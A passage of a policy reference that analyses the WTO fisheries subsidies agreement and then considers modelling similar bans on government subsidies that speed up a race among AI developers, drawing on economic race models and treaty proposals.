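The ban depends on findings of illegal fishing, but no country has to investigate, and a poor coastal country may have few patrol boats. A flag country that pays the subsidy has little reason to find against its own fleet. Many regional bodies decide by consensus, which can let a vessel's government keep it off the list. A country that inspects a suspicious vessel in port can report it, but the subsidising government need only consider the report and take whatever action it thinks appropriate.

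### Overfished stocks

A government may not subsidise fishing of a stock that the coastal country or the responsible regional body has recognised as overfished, based on the best scientific evidence available. This gives a country that fishes mainly in its own waters an incentive not to assess its stocks. If its fisheries ministry declares the cod overfished, for example, the country has to stop subsidising its own cod boats, whereas if the ministry never assesses the cod, the agreement requires only "special care" and "due restraint" in subsidising them.

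The exception for rebuilding is also wide. A government may keep paying a subsidy if the subsidy "or other measures" are meant to restore the stock to a biologically sustainable level, which the coastal country or regional body sets itself. Northland could therefore keep subsidising fuel for its cod boats while a catch limit brings the cod back. That is consistent with the economic model if boats stay within the limit. But the agreement sets no deadline for the stock to recover, and a weak catch limit might be enough to let the subsidies continue for years.

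### The unregulated high seas

The ban on subsidies for fishing in unregulated waters is the agreement's strictest rule, since a complainant only has to show where the subsidised fishing takes place. Developing countries get no extra time to comply. A government can still pay for disaster relief, but only in the affected area, for a limited period, and to restore a fleet or fishery to its pre-disaster level. An economic crisis does not count as a disaster.

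More than half of high-seas fishing would be unprofitable without subsidies and low wages, according to research cited in *The costs of subsidies and externalities of economic activities driving nature decline*. However, the ban doesn't affect most high-seas fishing, because regional bodies cover most of the high seas, at least for tuna. The best-known gap is in the south-west Atlantic, where no regional body manages the squid fishery just outside Argentina's waters.

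### Notification and disputes

Members already have to notify the WTO of their subsidies. For fishing subsidies, they must now also report the type of fishing each one supports and, "to the extent possible", the state of the stock, the size of the fleet, the catch and the names of the vessels that benefit. They must also send a yearly list of vessels and operators they have found fishing illegally. Poorer countries with small catches may send some of the extra data every four years.

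Each member also had a year to describe its fisheries laws and the steps it had taken to apply the bans. By late October 2026, about six weeks after the first members' deadline, only 28 had submitted notifications of any kind, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Several of them, including China, had sent the committee lists of illegal fishing. As with other subsidy notifications, members face no penalty for failing to submit them.

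Disputes follow the SCM Agreement's faster procedure for prohibited subsidies. The complainant does not have to prove that it lost sales or that the subsidy reduced the fish stock. In past cases about export subsidies, arbitrators allowed retaliation up to the full amount of the subsidy. The same approach would work for fishing subsidies because arbitrators would not have to estimate the value of the lost fish.

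A panel may not rule on a claim that depends on a disputed sea border, so if two countries claim the same waters, neither can use the WTO to enforce its finding that the other's boats fished there illegally. The agreement also doesn't fix the WTO's appeals problem. The US could block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Brazil all belong to the MPIA, an interim appeal arrangement, and could get a binding ruling against one another.

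### Help for poorer members

Developing countries can apply to a "Fish Fund" for help with the new duties. Contributions are voluntary, and seventeen members had pledged over $18 million by the time the agreement took effect, according to WeAreAquaculture's *First global treaty to curb harmful fishing subsidies enters into force* (2025). The fund has since approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million, or roughly $119,000 each. A grant of that size can pay for training and for drafting a law, but not for many of the patrol boats or stock surveys a coastal country needs to make the findings that trigger the bans. Zhao (2025), in *Promoting sustainable fishing*, also warns of unpredictable funding, difficult applications and vague selection criteria.

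### Who has joined

India became the 123rd member to accept the agreement on 20 July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies pact, becomes 123rd member to ratify* (2026). In November, Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) counted 42 members still outside, with almost 20 percent of the world's sea catch. (The two figures add up to 165, one short of the WTO's membership, probably because the EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each of its countries, and the EU is also a WTO member in its own right.)

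All the largest subsidisers in the OECD's data have joined. OECD's *Government support to fisheries in recent years* finds that 41 economies spent $10.7 billion a year from 2020 to 2022, and that six of them paid 85 percent of it:

| Subsidiser | Share of support |
|---|---|
| China | 36.1% |
| Japan | 12.4% |
| United States | 11.0% |
| Canada | 10.7% |
| EU countries | 8.0% |
| Brazil | 6.4% |

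South Korea, Russia and Taiwan are members too, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement establishing the World Trade Organization*. Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation, is the largest that has not joined.

The agreement has drawn in more of the key countries than most environmental treaties could hope to, but the big subsidisers gave up fairly little by joining. Most of their payments fall outside the bans because they go to legal boats fishing in managed waters for stocks that nobody has declared overfished. *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues that the rules leave major subsidisers room to continue while the paperwork falls hardest on poorer members.

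### The missing ban and the 2029 deadline

The wider ban would cover the subsidies that the open-access model is about. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, an earlier draft listed eight kinds, including subsidies for shipbuilding, equipment, fuel, ice and bait, and crew wages. *SubsidyExplorer*, a modelling study of the proposals, reports that nearly 99 percent of industrial fishing comes from countries that pay such subsidies. It estimates that proposals aimed mainly at these subsidies would leave between 0.34 and 8.11 percent more fish in the sea by 2050 than doing nothing. The range is wide because the proposals differed greatly in what they would prohibit.

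The US, India and Indonesia all oppose the current draft, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*. India and Indonesia want to protect small-scale fishers, and Indonesia also argues that the talks violate the UN Law of the Sea. India accepted the 2022 agreement partly because it doesn't restrict fuel, gear and boat-building subsidies, and wants developing countries to get different treatment in any further deal (IANS's *India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step* (2026) quotes its fisheries ministry). The fairness problem is real, since countries that have already built large fleets with public money would keep them, while others would lose the chance to do the same. But fish stocks recover no faster when the subsidies come from a poor country, so each exemption makes the ban less effective.

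The negotiations stopped for a year in mid-2025. Members began meeting again in the autumn of 2026 to exchange ideas and plan to resume full negotiations in 2027. The chair expects members to spend much of that year on subsidies for fishing far from home.

Under Article 12, the whole agreement, including its bans, ends on 15 September 2029, four years after it took effect, unless members adopt "comprehensive disciplines" or the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, decides otherwise. The clause was meant to stop governments from settling for the bans that were easiest to agree on. It also gives a government that dislikes the existing bans a way to end them, because the WTO normally decides by consensus and one member can block both a wider deal and an extension. Developing countries' exemption lasts until September 2027, so the bans may apply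 in full for only two years.

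## Could a similar ban cover subsidies that speed up an AI race?

Nobody appears to have proposed a ban on AI subsidies modelled on the fisheries agreement. The closest published idea is Chen's (2025) proposal, in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, for stricter WTO rules on subsidies that speed up the replacement of workers by AI, with protection for subsidies that help badly hit industries adjust. The three draft bans below are therefore this reference's own. They target AI racing subsidies, meaning public support that leads rival developers to build more capable AI faster in a way that makes others less safe.

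### What rival subsidies achieve

Economists often model a race as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose one company in Northland and one in Eastland compete for a prize worth V. A unit of effort costs Northland's company c₁ and Eastland's company c₂. Each adds effort until a slightly better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra cost, which gives:

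Northland's chance of winning = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)

total effort = V/(c₁ + c₂)

If the prize is $100 billion and a unit of effort costs $1, each company buys 25 billion units and has a 50 percent chance of winning. If Northland pays 20 percent of its company's costs, the company's cost per unit, c₁, falls to $0.80 and its chance of winning rises to 1/1.8, or about 56 percent. If Eastland does the same, each company's chance returns to 50 percent, but each now buys 31.25 billion units of effort, 25 percent more than without subsidies.

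If Eastland does not respond, Northland's subsidy costs taxpayers $6.2 billion and raises the company's expected profit by $5.9 billion, so it makes sense only if the government also wants the lead for other reasons, such as military strength. Suppose these reasons make the lead worth a further $100 billion to each government. The table shows each country's expected gain in billions of dollars, after subtracting the full cost of its effort.

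| | Eastland pays no subsidy | Eastland subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| Northland pays no subsidy | Northland 75, Eastland 75 | Northland 64, Eastland 80 |
| Northland subsidises | Northland 80, Eastland 64 | Northland 69, Eastland 69 |

Northland and Eastland each gain by subsidising, whatever the other does. So both subsidise, and each ends up about $6 billion worse off than if neither had. A ban that bound them both would leave each better off, even if AI posed no danger.

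But in this calculation, effort is useful only for beating the other side. If the extra $12.5 billion of effort also brought better medicines sooner, the subsidies might be worth paying. The case for a special rule on AI therefore depends on whether faster development is more dangerous.

### What models of AI races find

In an early model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) assume that safety work slows a developer down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each developer then cuts safety to improve its chance of winning the race, which encourages the others to cut theirs. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes a similar assumption about speed.

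People seem to behave this way in experiments too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players often chose unsafe development, even in the version that was riskiest for them. Players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. A subsidy to one side could therefore make the other side less careful, although players in a game have much less at stake than companies do.

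Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study subsidies directly. In their model, each developer divides its compute between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Two equations describe what the compute buys:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, and θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. A and B are constants. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy leads a developer to double both kinds of compute. The odds of avoiding a disaster then improve by 19 percent if θ is 0.5, but worsen by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. In general, when developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them reduces safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

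Subsidies to one developer have less consistent effects. A moderate subsidy can reduce safety, but a very large one can make a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can barely compete, which lets the favoured developer be careful. Jensen and his co-authors checked these results by computer for selected values but did not prove them in general. They also note that the result for very large subsidies may not hold if developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

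*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the "takeoff" period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that slows down gives safety research more time, but it may lose the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Gan adds up the risk from each month into a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A developer racing two others would accept another month's delay only if it cut H by at least 0.083, which is a fall of about 2 percentage points when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the three decided together, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize.

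| Gan's illustrative scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers race | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure for three racing developers is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress during the extra months. Otherwise, it just prolongs the danger.

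Racing can even be the better choice for the developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares two developers that race with two that advance only as fast as safety does. Suppose racing makes both developers' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the speed of racing. Keeping pace with safety would then give 5 percent growth, so the developers do better by racing if the risk of disaster is below about 5 percent a year. In the model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough, but it stops being stable when the risk is high enough, and the developers then hold back without any government rule.

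The companies in that model count only their own lost profits, so a risk they accept could still be much too high for everyone else. But nobody has reliably measured the yearly risk, or how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The models therefore give a reason to restrict subsidies for dangerous development, but not to ban all support for AI.

### Three draft bans

An AI agreement could copy the fisheries method and ban subsidies according to who receives them and what they support. It would need its own definition of a subsidy, because the SCM Agreement does not cover support for services such as rented computing. A complainant would have to prove only that the government paid and that one of the conditions below applied. Proving that the money had sped up a race would be nearly impossible.

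| No public support for | Fisheries model | Who makes the finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers found in breach of safety law | Illegal fishing | A regulator or court where the developer trains or sells its models | Incident reports, test results, training records |
| Training above a danger threshold without agreed safeguards | Overfished stocks | A joint technical body | Chip numbers, running times, electricity use, audits |
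| Training outside any oversight | Unregulated high seas | No finding needed | The data centre's location and a missing entry in a register |

### Developers that break safety law

Suppose Northland subsidises a developer that sells a model in Eastland without running the tests that Eastland's law requires. Eastland's regulator tells Northland about the investigation, hears the developer and imposes a penalty. Northland would then have to stop supporting the developer for a fixed period, such as a year. As with the ban on subsidies for illegal fishing, Northland could object to a serious procedural mistake but could not retry the case.

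This gives Eastland a lot of power. Whether a trawler is in Eastland's waters without a licence is a clear question of fact, but Eastland could use a vague safety law against a foreign competitor. The ban should therefore cover only a short list of agreed offences, such as hiding a serious accident, skipping a required test or lying to an auditor. It should also apply only after the developer has had a chance to appeal to a court.

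The ban would have no effect where companies had no law to break. On 29 September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that ignored it would not trigger the ban. Governments that wanted to keep paying subsidies would also have a reason not to turn such promises into law. To remove that incentive, the agreement would have to require every member to make the listed offences illegal.

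### Training above a danger threshold

The threshold must be something inspectors can measure, usually the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above a fixed limit and let a technical body pause training that looks dangerous. MIRI, the research institute behind the draft, suggests monitoring training from 10²² calculations and banning it above 10²⁴. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight above a threshold instead of a ban. A subsidy rule would be milder than either, because a developer that did not want the safeguards could continue with private money.

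A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover a wide range of commercial models, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only very large training runs. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a large EU gigafactory with 100,000 processors would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in about a month.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today can be matched by one that takes 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The technical body would have to lower the threshold regularly or add tests of what models can do, such as whether they can help someone make a biological weapon. It would also have to count linked training runs together, so that developers could not avoid the rule by splitting one run into several.

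A joint body should make the finding because a government has little reason to rule against its own subsidy programme. The body could compare the developer's records with chip purchases and electricity bills, and send inspectors if the figures did not match.

The agreement must also define the safeguards. If each government could choose its own, it could adopt weak ones and keep subsidizing, just as a weak catch limit can let a government keep subsidizing fishing of an overfished stock. Even good safeguards may achieve less than expected. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Developers race harder when development is safer, which offsets part of the gain.

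### Training outside any oversight

Suppose Northland's state investment fund finances a data centre in a country with no AI rules, and a developer trains a large model there. No regulator can inspect or stop the training. As under the fisheries agreement, Northland would break the ban by providing the money, wherever the data centre was and whoever owned it.

To apply this ban, members would keep a register of large training runs and the regulator responsible for each. A complainant would need the loan contract or budget record, evidence of large-scale training (such as chip deliveries), and proof that nobody had registered it. Some countries might offer to register any training run, as some now do with ships, so registration should count only if the regulator can enter the data centre, see the training records and halt the run.

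This would be the easiest of the bans to negotiate, because few governments would want to defend paying for unsupervised training of dangerous systems. The ban might not stop any current programme, but it would make it harder for a country to attract subsidised developers by promising not to regulate them.

### Large benefits and no stock to measure

Scientists can estimate how many cod are left, and beyond a certain point more fishing produces fewer fish. AI has no equivalent stock, and more investment usually produces more capable systems, some of which will help to treat diseases or make work easier. A ban that delayed these benefits would harm people, even if nobody could see the harm.

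This objection would defeat a general ban on AI subsidies. It is weaker against the draft bans, because those let governments fund medical AI, safety research, small models and large models with safeguards. The fisheries agreement also depends on an official decision that a stock is overfished, and scientists often disagree about that. Still, negotiators setting an AI threshold would face much greater uncertainty, because new catch data can correct a wrong estimate for cod, but there are no data on past AI catastrophes to correct a wrong threshold.

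### How much would the bans slow development?

Private companies pay for most AI computing. American buyers imported computers worth $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026, most of them probably servers for private data centres. All seven EU gigafactories together will receive at most about €10 billion in public funding over several years, equal to roughly two weeks of those imports. Virginia and Georgia together give up about $4 billion a year in tax revenue through data-centre exemptions. China is the big exception, as its planned $295 billion network of data centres would cost about as much as a year of American computer imports.

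In the contest model, a subsidy of 20 percent to every developer raises effort by 25 percent, while a subsidy of 2 percent raises it by only about 2 percent. If developers keep using the same share of their compute for research, then by Gan's formula for the length of takeoff, the 20 percent subsidy would shorten the 18 months by about 37 days and the 2 percent subsidy by about three days. Banning a small subsidy would therefore do very little to slow the race.

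Supporters could reply that public money sometimes pays for things private investors will not. A loan guarantee can get a power station built years earlier, and a government can create a competitor that would not otherwise exist. In Gan's main scenario, adding a fourth developer makes the other three race harder, and this matters more than making compute slightly cheaper. That result depends on how the model divides the risk among developers, but the total risk still rises under a different assumption in the cases Gan calculates.

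A ban could also keep subsidies from growing. Governments can more easily agree not to pay 20 percent of developers' costs before companies and voters depend on the money. But to slow AI development substantially, governments would also have to regulate private training.

### Military programmes and chips with many uses

Governments would insist on exempting their armed forces, as they do in trade agreements through the security exception. A developer could then train a model under a defence contract and sell a version of it to the public. The agreement could limit this by exempting only systems that a defence ministry runs itself, in separate facilities, and by requiring a company to repay the subsidy if it later sells the model commercially.

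Those limits would not cover secret military programmes, which may be the most dangerous kind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that restraint between two countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A subsidy ban would not assure either country that it would have this time. It could even make things worse if governments moved civilian projects into military laboratories, where outside auditors cannot go. A trade agreement has no good way to address this problem, which requires arms control with inspections that both armies accept.

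Chips raise a different problem because chipmakers cannot know how their products will be used. The same processor can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or recommend films. The draft bans therefore apply to the developer and the training run, not to the chip plant. A data-centre operator that accepts public money would have to report any customer that crosses the threshold, as banks report large cash payments.

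This solution leaves out nearly all the chip subsidies that governments pay today, although cheaper chips eventually make training cheaper for everyone. Under Jensen et al.'s result, cheaper training could raise or lower safety. The omission seems right, because banning subsidies for chip plants on the grounds that some of their output might train dangerous AI would also stop support for chips in cars and hospital equipment.

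### Countries that are behind

Poorer countries want public computing because their researchers cannot afford to rent computing power, and they would suspect that a ban was meant to keep them dependent. The threshold addresses much of this concern. By August 2026, India had approved an average of about 39,000 subsidised GPU hours for each project in its scheme. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, the average project could use about 6 × 10²² operations. That is less than a tenth of even the draft treaty's strict limit of 10²⁴, and less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

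Richer countries without a leading AI company would have a stronger complaint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of such countries could build frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' security and sovereignty. A project like that would depend on public money, while American companies can raise private capital. A subsidy ban could therefore protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics make the same complaint about government plans to slow AI development.

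The partnership could still receive subsidies if it accepted the agreed safeguards and oversight. Meeting these requirements might cost a newcomer proportionately more than an established company, so the agreement should not limit how much members can pay for safety tests and audits. Shared testing centres would reduce the cost further.

Part of the problem would remain. In Gan's main scenario, adding a competitor increases the danger. Jensen and his co-authors find that helping a weaker developer catch up can reduce safety when better performance makes systems much harder to control. If these models are right, spreading control of AI conflicts with developing it safely. Governments might reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid depending on two or three foreign companies, but they should not assume that more competition is safer.

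### Getting the WTO to agree

A ban within the WTO would normally need consensus, so a single member could block it. Members took 21 years to agree on the first fisheries bans, while in Gan's scenario three racing AI developers complete the takeoff in 18 months.

The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 showed how little WTO members can now agree on. They decided to continue the fisheries negotiations and make recommendations to the next conference, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference (MC14) concludes with adopted decisions*. But they could not agree to extend the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, and IISD reports that disagreement over digital trade also blocked the other large items. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* describes a draft on WTO reform that left the main recommendations to the next conference.

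One practical problem is that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions begin, as Cameroon, the host, later told members, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). The larger problem for a subsidy ban is that the main governments all pay subsidies. For that reason, CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, considers enforcing the existing subsidy rules diplomatically impossible. The EU submitted reform papers in July 2026, according to Perrone's *WTO Reform and Industrial Policy*, but the US mostly pursues its complaints about Chinese subsidies through tariffs and other measures of its own.

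A smaller group can write an agreement that binds only its members, but adding it to the WTO's rules still requires consensus. At Yaoundé, 165 of the 166 members supported adding an agreement that makes foreign investment easier, and 129 had joined it, according to Geneva Watch (2026). India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* explains that India, the only member to refuse, feared damage to the WTO's founding principles and wanted safeguards for such agreements first. If one country can stop an agreement with that much support, an AI subsidy ban that restricts the largest economies has little chance of being added.

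### A treaty outside the WTO

A separate treaty would need only its signatories' consent, so it could go ahead without India's. World Commerce Review's *A plan to revitalise the WTO* suggests that the EU and its partners should be ready to make agreements outside the organisation if necessary. For AI subsidies, the essential members would be the US and China, probably joined by the EU and other governments that finance very large data centres. Unless both the US and China join, the contest model predicts the outcome each fears, in which it limits its subsidies and the other gains the lead.

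Putting the ban in a treaty outside the WTO would also have drawbacks. The treaty would need its own dispute panels and penalties. Members could stop sharing chips or research with a country that broke the rules, but a new tariff on goods from a country outside the treaty would usually breach the GATT unless the security exception covered it. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, belongs to the WTO but might not be able to sign a treaty with China. The draft treaty MIRI published would instead ask Taiwan to declare that it will follow the rules and accept inspections.

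Putting the subsidy bans into a broader AI safety treaty would make more sense than negotiating them alone. Such a treaty would already need a threshold, a technical body and inspectors, so the bans would add little work. They would also give the treaty a useful first penalty, because stopping a subsidy is easier than closing a data centre. The treaty would have to specify when its limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that existing proposals leave this unclear. The fisheries agreement's automatic expiry would be a poor model, because a country that wanted to race could wait for the limits to lapse.

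Any such treaty would face serious opposition. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that a badly designed agreement limiting American AI could undermine the peace and prosperity it was meant to protect. The warning is fair for a treaty without inspections, which would restrain an honest party more than a dishonest one. It is less persuasive against a ban that only withdraws public money, since private development could continue.

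### Disclosure as a smaller step

Governments could begin by publishing the details of each large award of money or computing time, including the developer, the amount, the number of GPU hours, the largest training run and the regulator that supervised it. These disclosures would not stop a subsidy, but they would provide the evidence that all three bans require. They would also show whether public support is large enough to be worth restricting.

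WTO members have a poor record of disclosing their subsidies. At the end of April 2026, 100 members had not submitted their subsidy notifications for 2025, and 80 had still not submitted those for 2021, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency*. An AI register would need a penalty for failing to report. For example, members could presume that an unreported award had supported training above the threshold, and the government that made it would have to prove otherwise.

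Information about funding is also less useful than information about progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies find it harder to keep to a safe pace if each can hide its newest system for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before the other responds. Publishing grant amounts would not reveal a hidden system. The duty should therefore include test results for subsidized models, with details that could help criminals either delayed or shared confidentially.

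More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can stop permanently but are unsure whether their rival is rational enough to stop too. If news of the rival's actions travels very slowly, both may race until disaster. But with moderate trust, somewhat faster news can also do harm, because each company then prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A yearly subsidy report would be far too slow for this, so large training runs would need reports within days.

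A government can also act without a treaty by writing the bans into its own grant contracts. The AI Now Institute's *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* proposes that the US Congress attach enforceable conditions to all federal investment in AI companies. A contract could require safety tests and let officials recover the money if a developer skipped them. Developers that need public money would probably accept these terms, but the largest could refuse and lose only a small part of their budgets.
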